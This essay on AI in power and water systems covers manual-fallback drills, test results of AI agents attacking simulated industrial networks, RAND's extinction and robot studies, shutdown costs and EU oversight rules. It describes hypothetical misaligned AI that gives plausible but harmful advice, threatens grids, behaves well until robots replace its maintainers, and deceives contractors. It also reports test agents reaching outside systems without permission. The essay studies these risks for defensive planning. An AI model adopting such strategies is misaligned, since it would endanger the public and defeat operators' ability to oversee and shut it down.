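| Enough staff | Ukrainian crews had to travel to each substation | Companies cut jobs that the AI makes unnecessary |
| Usable records | One Hydro plant had its orders on paper, while others searched the rubbish | Plans change too often for a printed copy to stay useful |
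| Slack in time and stock | Mild weather helped in Ukraine, while just-in-time supply left little stock in car making | The AI saves money by trimming stock and reserves |

AI probably does the most damage to the supply of skilled people, because companies see little reason to train someone for a job that software does better. Hydro's retired workers could return because they had once done the work by hand, but a plant that has used automation for 40 years may have no workers with that experience left.

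Slack is nearly as vulnerable, because owners often buy AI to reduce it, for example by keeping fewer plants in reserve or fewer parts in stock. They see the savings every month but notice the lost protection only during a failure. Ordinary software and cost-cutting managers have trimmed stock for decades, so AI would be speeding up an old trend.

Outdated records are a less obvious problem. Lichtervelde's printout could be used for a week because the orders changed slowly. If an AI revises a plan every five minutes, a copy printed in the morning is useless by the afternoon. Operators would need a simpler plan that they could follow without the AI, even if it cost more. They would also need instruments that did not depend on the AI to show the current state of the equipment, such as which breakers were open.

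Local controls are the easiest to keep if the company retains them from the start. Google's data centres kept ordinary control rules beneath their AI, and the Ukrainian companies kept their manual switches after installing remote control. Adding manual controls back to a factory designed without them would be much more expensive. An AI that could lock the local controls, or override a person using them, would make them useless when people need to take over from it.

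### How a misaligned AI would differ from these attackers

The attackers in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro made their presence obvious. Lights went out, cursors moved by themselves and ransom notes appeared on screens. A misaligned scheduler might give no such signs, and being able to run the system by hand does little to make operators suspect a problem.

Returning to normal would also be harder. Hydro rebuilt its computers from backups kept separate from its IT platform but, as with the controllers at the Polish heat plant, a backup of an AI model would not help if it held the same faulty objective. Assante raised a similar problem after the Ukrainian attack, when he asked how a utility that no longer trusted its substations could know that nothing harmful was still hidden in them. With a misaligned model, the company might have to wait for a new system and find a way to test it, and staff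 would have to run the plant by hand until then.

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises companies to practise for a breach of their control systems and to assume that the control system is actively working against safe operation. A plan based on that assumption cannot rely on the controller to shut down the plant, report its condition or hand over to the staff. Waymo's recall of its cars in December 2025 would not meet this standard, because it relied on the cars' own software.

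### Regular drills without AI

One proposal would require operators to prove, through regular drills, that they can run their core service without AI for a fixed period, such as 72 hours. A written promise that staff will "switch to manual" would not count. The operator would name the people who can switch off the AI and specify when they should do so. It would measure how long staff took to get the plant under stable manual control, how many errors they made, and what share of them had taken part in a drill.

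The direct cost of a drill without the AI could be small. If the AI saves a plant £1 million a year in energy, running without it for three days gives up about £8,000. Overtime and training would probably cost more. But if a grid company has given up reserve plants because its AI can manage with fewer, it has to hire some back to hold the drill safely. A mistake during the drill could also cut off customers or damage equipment, and the company would have to explain why it took that risk on an ordinary working day.

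The drill therefore costs the most for the companies that most need it. A company that cannot safely switch off its AI for three days, even after months of preparation, should not expect to manage without it in an emergency. It could start with a single unit, a quiet weekend or a simulator, and expand the drill as its staff improve. A simulator avoids the danger but cannot reveal that a manual valve has rusted shut or that half the people on the list have left.

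A 72-hour test would also be too short to cover everything. It would cover the restoration of power in Ukraine, which took less than six hours, but not the year without normal automation that followed, or the six to eight weeks that Hydro's staff worked without their usual computers. People can get through three days on overtime and goodwill, but a stoppage of several weeks requires full extra shifts, spare parts and a way to send invoices. A company could test some of this on paper by drawing up a two-month staff rota and checking whether it has enough qualified people to fill it.

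Operators may also practise for the wrong event. Hydro had detailed plans and had rehearsed a cyberattack, but Molland says nobody had imagined one so large. The rehearsals still helped it mobilise quickly. E-ISAC and SANS recommend training for varied scenarios, because attackers adapt to what defenders expect. Operators that use AI could run some drills in which the system becomes unavailable and others in which it keeps giving plausible but harmful advice. The second kind would test whether staff notice that they need to take over. Companies that share an AI supplier should also avoid all relying on the same contractors or neighbours for help, since they might have to switch off their systems on the same day.

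There seems to be little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that infrastructure operators hold drills of this kind, and even less about how well their staff perform. Some may hold them privately, since publishing a poor result would embarrass the company and might help an attacker. The closest published example is still the Trane tests, which ran without AI on alternate days. On those days the automatic fallback controlled the cooling, and nobody had to run it by hand.

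Regular drills might also make people more willing to switch off a suspect system. If the company already switches the AI off every few months, an engineer who doubts it can bring the next drill forward.

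## Tests of AI agents on simulated power and water systems

Narrow permissions and an off switch protect a plant only from an AI that its operator has installed. An AI that could break into control systems from outside would not need anyone to connect it. If breaking in is easy enough, building AI into power and water systems may give a misaligned AI little extra leverage, and keeping AI out may offer little protection. Several tests in 2026 lend some support to this objection.

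### Planning an attack

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) explains in the 21 October Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the models received information about a possible target and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

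| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 89.5 to 92.9% |
| Three others that Frenos considered advanced | 17.9 to 31.9% |
| Best non-US model that anyone can download | 36.2% |
| Best US model that anyone can download | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare these scores with other tests. A low score might reflect a model's refusal to plan attacks as much as a lack of ability.

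The models only planned attacks, and Frenos acknowledged, according to Yeni Şafak, that they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos also said the research did not show that AI could pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos is a security company, so it has some interest in alarming results. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had guided the models with fairly simple software, and that better tools could have raised the scores.

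### Carrying out an attack in a simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had models attack two simulated networks. The attack on the first, a company's office network, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second network, called Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the office network in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to handle industrial equipment.

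A month later, a newer version of the same model completed the office network in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office network in 3 of 10 runs.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in the next. But the first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI expects that a larger computing budget would raise the scores further.

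The conditions also favoured the models. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, AISI gave the models their initial access, and there was no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to advanced AI, concluded in August that a small set of closed models were no longer the only ones able to break into a weakly defended company network unaided.

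The American contractor Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in a mock factory in Virginia, which had hundreds of devices, including working controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives, and that in the last test a model took control of the arm and moved it. The models started out knowing little more than the network's boundaries. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. The models needed human approval before any physical action. The article does not give the number of attempts each objective took, so the test shows that the models can meet these objectives but not how often they succeed.

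Earlier results on electricity equipment were weaker. *CritBench* (2026) gave models 81 tasks based on digital substations, where equipment communicates over a network. The models knew the technical standards and could interpret fixed diagrams, but did worse when they had to keep track of a system that changed as they acted. The paper dates from April, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes how AI agents under test at several organisations also reached real outside systems without permission in 2026. There are no public reports that they physically damaged infrastructure. In November, outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation about rogue AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the evidence pointed to a shortage of network capacity, a router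 installation and a software bug.

### Why entering a network may not cause damage

Intruders who reach a plant's controls still need to know how to use them. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes from this review that the attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attacker understood it. One intruder who understood the machinery destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer. Such cases are uncommon; the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

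AI could make this knowledge easier to get. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. These documents would help most with standard equipment, and less with a plant whose engineers have spent 20 years modifying it without writing down every detail.

Sending a valid command also doesn't guarantee control of a process. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that already have access to industrial controllers, notes that a command may not affect the process, that the controller's own program may overwrite it, or that its effect may not last. Suppose an intruder stops the pump that fills a water tower holding a day's supply. If the controller restarts the pump a minute later, customers notice nothing. If the pump stays off, staff still have most of a day to notice the falling level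 and start the pump by hand. A power grid has no such tank, so opening enough breakers cuts off customers at once, as it did in Ukraine. Tight coupling therefore makes a brief break-in more useful to an intruder.

Local protection can also help. In Booz Allen's tests, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. But the models often found another way to reach their objective, so a single obstacle may only delay them. An interlock with its own sensor and no network connection is harder to bypass remotely, although tripping it may be enough for an intruder who only wants to interrupt service.

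Real networks may also have people and software watching for intruders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on realistic simulated networks and found that they missed some weaknesses, struggled with long attacks, varied widely from run to run and left warning signs when they faced defences. Defenders may still not respond to these signs in time. In a 2026 SANS survey, only 18 percent of respondents were very confident that their industrial security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

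The few known AI-assisted attacks on real infrastructure have not caused serious disruption so far. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that attackers used commercial models to speed up a break-in at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, but that investigators found no evidence that they reached the control systems. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful, including two against critical infrastructure operators, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). A Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), adds that the operators had no serious interruptions. The attackers may not have wanted to cause any, so the lack of serious interruptions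 is only modest evidence that they were unable to.

### Breaking in compared with authorised access

An AI that an operator has connected to its equipment can avoid most of these difficulties. The comparison below assumes that this AI has permission to issue commands.

| | Break-in | Authorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Any step may alert defenders | Harmful commands can look like normal work |
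| Reliability | 3 of 10 runs on AISI's undefended industrial network | Commands within the AI's limits normally work |
| Speed | About 16 minutes to the control zone in one Booz Allen run | As fast as the AI normally sends commands |
| Number of sites | Many attempts at once, with mixed success | Every site on the platform |

Detection is probably the largest difference. Suppose a break-in takes 32 steps, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that they notice at least one step is

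1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81,

or 81 percent. An authorised AI does not have to take any of those steps. Its first suspicious act may be the harmful command itself, which the staff may mistake for a clever adjustment.

How easily defenders can spot AI agents is still uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In October, Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents could explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. The Centre's assessment predates AISI's results for Mythos Preview, so it may already be out of date.

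The steps before the harmful command also give defenders some time. Sixteen minutes might be enough to disconnect a network if someone is watching and has the authority to act, but it is too short for a chain of phone calls and approvals. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial security at Siemens Energy, described the problem in POWER as "minutes to exploit, months to recover", though the months partly reflect how long companies take to discover a break-in. An authorised AI may not need those earlier steps, so defenders may not have even the 16 minutes.

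The number of sites matters most for a large failure. If an AI tried to break into 20 utilities and had a 30 percent chance at each, roughly its success rate on Cooling Tower, it would almost certainly get into at least one. It would get into six on average, but would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting into ten or more. An authorised AI that manages equipment for all 20 already has access to all of them. Real success rates could be much lower than in AISI's simulation, and an attack on one utility might alert the others. But an AI could keep trying, and the same attack could work on all utilities that share a weakness.

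Authorised access is not always more dangerous than a break-in at a single site. An installed AI may have permission to change a few settings within fixed limits, as in the Trane tests, while an intruder with an administrator's rights might be able to change the limits themselves. But staff have every reason to remove an intruder once they discover it. If they come to suspect an AI that balances their grid, removing it also means replacing the work it does.

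Integrating an AI into a plant can also make a break-in easier. AISI's models began with access to the network, and Frenos gave its models information about their targets. An AI that works inside a plant has both, and it may know the plant better than any outsider could. Even if its permissions are narrow, it might use this access and knowledge to reach other equipment. Operators therefore need to protect the rest of the network from the AI as well as limit the commands it may send.

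The SANS survey suggests that many organisations do not even know what their AI can control. In the survey, 37 percent of organisations were using or piloting AI for industrial automation, production or process control. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26 percent could send data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26 percent could do so. Help Net Security explains that these systems often involve an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment vendor, none of which documents whether the combined system can send commands.

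The objection is strongest for a poorly defended site with standard equipment, where a capable AI might get control even if the operator had not installed one. It is much weaker for a failure across many sites at once, because a shared platform gives dependable access to all of them, whereas an intruder would have to break into each site separately. That difference will shrink if AI agents become reliable against real defences.

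### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophic outcome could be, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or lasting damage to democracy worldwide.

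Two of the risks with the highest average severity, 3.49, are directly relevant to AI agents that can break into networks. One was dangerous capabilities, which includes skill at cyberattacks and covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from misuse. The other was the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for the first and 21.0 percent for the second if governments and companies took no further measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to about 12 percent. The estimate for AI misalignment, which they rated separately, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent.

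These figures cover every route to a catastrophe, not only blackouts, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. The $100 billion threshold is also high, since the 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $10 billion at most. The experts answered before AISI's results of April and May 2026, which might have changed some minds.

The experts rated "AI infrastructure providers", meaning companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data, among the least vulnerable groups. The term does not include power or water companies. Among 14 sectors of the economy, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They gave lower ratings to sectors that used less AI, including agriculture and manufacturing.

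One participant wrote that the most vulnerable sectors were those with AI deeply embedded in critical decisions, and the sector ratings fit that comment. But the ratings are weak evidence about control of equipment, because they also reflect risks such as fraud, disinformation and loss of privacy, which can harm a bank or a news organisation even if AI controls no equipment there.

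## RAND's argument that an AI would still need human maintainers

An AI that gained control of a power grid, whether it broke in or used access its operators had given it, would still depend on electricity that people produce. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, considered this dependence in a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that an AI that couldn't keep going without people would fail to wipe them out. The argument is fairly convincing for extinction, but the dependence offers much less protection against smaller disasters, and it will weaken if robots become able to do the repairs.

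### The three extinction scenarios

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer explains their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They looked at how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to do this, and they excluded disasters that left survivors.

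This standard is very hard to meet. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table gives the team's conclusions, drawn from Vermeer's account and from quotations of the study in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Conclusion | Main obstacle for an AI |
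|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered disease | Extinction cannot be ruled out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make vast amounts of potent greenhouse gases in secret |

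The team therefore found at least one possible exception to its own hypothesis. It also identified four things that an AI would need in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing.

Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to.

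The four requirements come from reasoning about scenarios, because nobody can test them by experiment. They are most useful for identifying what would have to change for an AI to become more dangerous. Building AI into infrastructure directly affects the second requirement, because an AI cannot make chemicals or open a circuit breaker unless it controls the equipment or gets people to operate it. An operator that connects an AI to its plant gives it some of that control.

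### What an AI needs to keep running

The third requirement comes from an AI's physical needs. An AI runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling. At present, people do nearly all the work of delivering fuel to power stations, repairing lines after storms and making parts to replace worn pumps. An AI that killed these people, or wrecked the grid that supplied it, would therefore disable itself. The Sociable quotes a passage from the study on the disease scenario, in which AI's infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would need to stay active after that point to find the survivors.

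A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how quickly this might happen. Suppose 1 percent of a data centre's servers fail each month and nobody replaces them. After five years, 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, or about 55 percent, would still work, and a capable AI could probably manage with those. But the site also needs power, cooling and a network connection, and losing any one of them stops everything. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing in any month and nobody can repair it, the chance that all three are still working after six months is

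0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15.

If an AI had copies at 50 such sites and the sites failed independently, seven or eight copies would survive that long on average. But if the sites shared a grid and it failed, the AI could lose nearly all its copies in a day.

Spare parts and backup generators would keep an AI running for a while, but someone has to deliver the generators' fuel. The people who deliver it and the people who make the parts need food, roads and working phones. An AI that tried to keep only its own technicians alive would therefore have to keep a large part of the economy running. This makes RAND's argument stronger than it would be if an AI depended only on data-centre staff.

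### Harm that leaves the maintainers alive

The need for human maintainers does not restrain a system like the grid scheduler, whose decisions don't factor in its own survival. Vermeer's point that extinction could not happen by accident doesn't apply to ordinary infrastructure failures, which are usually accidental, as the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 were.

Even an AI that wanted to survive could do great harm without endangering itself. If it ran in Sweden, it could black out a city in Italy and lose nothing. It could also damage a service it did not use, such as a city's drinking water, as long as enough people elsewhere kept its power and cooling running. RAND's threshold excludes such cases because the study counted only the death of everyone. An AI that needed a tenth of the population to maintain it would still not need to keep the rest alive.

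An AI could also use threats to get around this problem. If it controlled several regional grids, it could shut down one and threaten the others, and it would never have to damage the grid it relied on if people gave in. People might doubt a threat to destroy the AI's own power supply, but they would have good reason to believe one against any other region.

An AI with long-term plans could also wait, like the influence-seeking systems that Paul Christiano describes. If it needs people now but expects robots to replace them in ten years, its best course may be to do its job well until then. The need for maintainers would still give people ten years to find out what the system is aiming at, but the delay would be of little use if they took its good behavior during that time as proof that it is safe.

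### Taking control without killing everyone

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the researchers had tried to predict the methods of something much more intelligent than themselves, and had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three they studied. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, but it is a weaker objection to the four requirements, because an AI using another method would presumably still need electricity.

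The Observatory's main objection was that conquerors rarely kill everyone. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI that took control by forcing a surrender could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It might also take control without force, by manipulating what people believed or paying them with stolen money.

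An AI that forced a surrender would still have maintainers, because the conquered population could do the work. The AI would need people to obey it, and would have no reason to kill those who did. But in the Rotterdam example, Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to rely on people to enforce its orders on other people. It might find them, as dictators do, but any of them could change sides or reveal what they knew.

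In the comments, one reader defended RAND for choosing a deliberately narrow question and accused the Observatory of changing it. The reader seems right that RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not how easily it could take control. But the Observatory answered that control makes killing everyone easier, because whoever has control can order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and an AI would be in no hurry.

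RAND's fourth requirement is the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the Observatory's scenario depends on the same ability. They differ mainly over how hard it would be to use. For the disease scenario, RAND thought an AI would need either human help or widespread, generally capable robots, and the Observatory objected that RAND had given too little weight to hiring people. Hiring looks quite plausible for infrastructure, because a contractor who gets a proper work order and prompt payment may have no reason to ask whether a person wrote the order.

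### Robots that could do the repairs

Robots could remove an AI's need for human help altogether. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, September 2025) warned that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under hostile control. The paper counts self-driving cars and drones as robots, as well as machines with arms and legs, and it considers threats from hostile states and criminals as well as misaligned AI.

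For the warning to hold, the robots would have to move around easily, handle objects skillfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Many of them would also have to share a weakness, such as a common supplier. A robot vacuum cleaner meets hardly any of these conditions. Vermeer and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed on when AGI would arrive, and that many problems remained in building AI models for general-purpose robots. They still thought a generally capable robot could plausibly appear in the near future.

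Such a robot would not immediately make an AI independent of people. Robots that can replace a failed server may be unable to repair a high-voltage transformer, and they need batteries, motors and repairs of their own. To do without people, an AI would need robots for every essential job, including mining the metal and making the chips for more robots. If robots could do 95 percent of these jobs, the AI would still need people for the rest, because leaving those jobs undone would eventually stop everything. But it would need far fewer people, and it could find it easier to pay, deceive or threaten a few thousand specialists than several million workers.

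Robots could also let an AI meet two of RAND's four requirements at once. Suppose an AI had a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each requirement. If the four were independent, its chance of meeting all of them would be 1 in 10,000. But if the AI met the second requirement, control over physical systems, by controlling robots that could do all the maintenance, it would also meet the third, and its chance of meeting all four would rise to 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but multiplying the separate probabilities would understate the overall chance whenever one development could satisfy several requirements.

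The same robots could leave people more dependent. An AI could stop needing human repair crews at about the time that people found they had too few of their own. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that disrupts a third of America's container shipping. Afterwards, people no longer trust the robots, but trained human repair workers may be scarce because robots have taken over much of their work.

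The paper's first remedy is for manufacturers to build specialised robots with only the hardware the job requires, because a hijacked robot without hands can do less damage than one with them. Rules could limit a robot's speed and strength, and allow it to install software only while plugged into an authorised charging station. Authorised people could use an encrypted channel to direct it away from danger. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. In the most sensitive places, governments could ban certain robots or forbid the use of AGI to control any mobile robot.

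Some of these measures would work better against an outside attacker than against a misaligned system. A charging station would deliver a manufacturer's faulty update as reliably as a good one, so manufacturers would also need to release updates in stages. The robot's own software has to carry out a command to go somewhere safe, which is the same weakness as in Waymo's recall of its cars. Limits built into the hardware are more reliable, because a software update can't give a robot stronger motors or more memory.

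Specialised robots have a further advantage that the paper does not discuss. A robot that can only replace servers leaves the transformers to people, so AI still depends partly on human maintainers. That dependence would end if companies eventually built a specialised robot for every job.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are few, if any, restrictions on robots that nobody would regret. The features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and a company whose robots can do only one job will lose business to competitors with more versatile robots. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines, and manufacturers could follow the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose. The researchers want governments to act early, before designs and habits become hard to change. They are probably right about the timing, but this means asking companies to accept costs for a danger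 that has not yet appeared.

### The cost of switching off

Dependence also runs the other way, because people come to rely on AI. An operator who suspects that an AI is misaligned has to weigh the harm it might do against the cost of working without it. In its simplest form, switching it off makes sense if

chance that the AI is misaligned × harm avoided > cost of switching it off.

Suppose a misaligned scheduler would eventually cause £200 million of damage. When the grid company first installs it, going back to the old method for a few weeks costs £2 million, so the company should switch the scheduler off if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of misalignment. Ten years later, the company has given up its spare plants and its experienced planners have retired. Switching the scheduler off now costs £60 million, so the company would need evidence of more than a 30 percent chance of misalignment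 to justify it, even though the scheduler is no more trustworthy than before.

In the most extreme case, an AI has spread to computers around the world and nobody can find a way to shut it down. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the US government might try on its own and at short notice, assuming the AI was dangerous enough to justify enormous damage.

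| Option | Cost to people | Why the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Widespread damage to power, communications and computers, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and the AI may have backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Disruption to industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces | It may find other connections, and isolating it does not remove it |
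| Releasing other AI tools to starve it of computing power or delete it | The tools may themselves get out of control | It may be more capable than the tools |

Vermeer found all three unlikely to work reliably. He thought the AI tools were relatively more promising but called them highly speculative. Even if an internet shutdown succeeded, people would still have to find the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet.

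Vermeer argues that using an electromagnetic pulse against an AI would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's plans than to people's ability to survive and fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, destroying the power grid would mainly weaken its human opponents. The relative harm of cutting the power therefore also depends on whether the AI needs human maintainers. A long power cut would badly impair an AI that needs human crews to restore its electricity, but one with its own robots may recover before hospitals do. Vermeer assumed that a sufficiently threatening AI could already function without maintainers, which helps to explain why his results are so bleak.

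He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because he wanted options that would work worldwide. Local measures would be far less disruptive against an AI that runs in known places. A grid company that knows where its scheduler runs can disconnect it without disrupting the internet, provided the company has another way to balance the grid.

Knowing what to disconnect may be the harder part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, each with different people playing senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was behind it. About a week later in the scenario, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer networks around the world and also controlled some robots, power systems and water supplies.

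The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. A government that guessed wrong could start a conflict with another country while the AI kept spreading. Many participants thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be almost impossible. Their pessimism is weak evidence about real AI, because the scenario's designers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread. The participants' requests are more useful. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. They also realised that much of the information they needed would belong to the companies that owned the networks.

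Backup systems are useful whoever the attacker is, so a government can buy them without first settling that question. They also make a shutdown less disruptive, so an operator needs less evidence before acting. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

### Workers who can refuse

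The need for human workers can limit how AI is used long before anyone considers shutting down the internet. Suppose an electricity company decides to let an AI override its safety relays, and engineers have to rewire the substations first. If they think the plan is dangerous, they can refuse, warn the regulator or resign, and the company has to take them seriously because it cannot do the work without them. If robots could do the rewiring, the company could go ahead despite the engineers' objections, and people would have lost some influence even if no AI had disobeyed its instructions.

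The same reasoning applies to a whole society. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI and robots did most of that work, ordinary people would have less leverage. On this view, safety while AI still needs maintainers comes partly from the maintainers' bargaining power, and replacing them one job at a time could reduce that power with no clear point at which to stop.

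One objection is that people have sources of influence besides their work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and can go to court. If people kept these rights, they might live well on what the machines produced and still decide how the machines were used. But rights need someone to enforce them, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might have less reason to do so, though how much less is hard to say. Some governments might keep honouring those rights out of habit or conviction. The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because they live among working people who expect to be pensioners themselves.

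Workers can refuse to maintain a misaligned AI only if they know their work supports it. A crew sent to repair a power line may not know that the line feeds such an AI, and would probably repair it anyway if it also fed a hospital. Refusing repairs can harm the public more than the AI, especially if the AI has backup power and the public does not. Refusal works much better for preventing a dangerous connection than for removing an AI that already runs an essential service.

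The number of workers matters too. If 500 technicians maintain a group of data centres, an order to do something dangerous has to go through many people, any of whom might report it. If robots take over 95 percent of the work, 25 technicians remain. Each is harder to replace and so has more power to stop the work, but an AI, or a company that wanted to avoid questions, would have only 25 people to win over.

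## Rules that require human oversight of AI in infrastructure

A company that could run its grid with very few people may still employ more if the law requires it. A European Union law will require human oversight of some infrastructure AI from December 2027. Security agencies from seven countries have published voluntary guidance, and researchers have proposed ways to match oversight to the task. All of these measures are meant to keep people in control, but none sets a minimum time for a supervisor to intervene or requires neighbouring operators to buy from different suppliers.

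Suppose a grid company buys an AI that chooses which circuit breakers to open and close. When a line carries too much power, opening a breaker elsewhere can send some of that power along another route, but a bad choice overloads that route. The AI could recommend an action for an operator to carry out, as TenneT's GridOptions does, or it could operate the breakers itself.

### Which grid systems the EU AI Act covers

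The AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Railways are not on this list. *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

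The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. A system that only improves performance or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

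The vendor decides the intended purpose. A switching AI sold as a way to prevent dangerous overloads is probably high-risk, but a vendor that sells the same software as a way to cut costs could argue that it only improves efficiency. A regulator could reply that a bad switching decision can black out a hospital. That argument would be strong for an AI that operates breakers and weaker for one that suggests cheaper arrangements a day ahead.

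A misaligned AI may do exactly what its training rewarded, so its vendor could claim that nothing had failed or malfunctioned. A court might well reject that defence, but the vendor has to classify the product long before a case could reach court.

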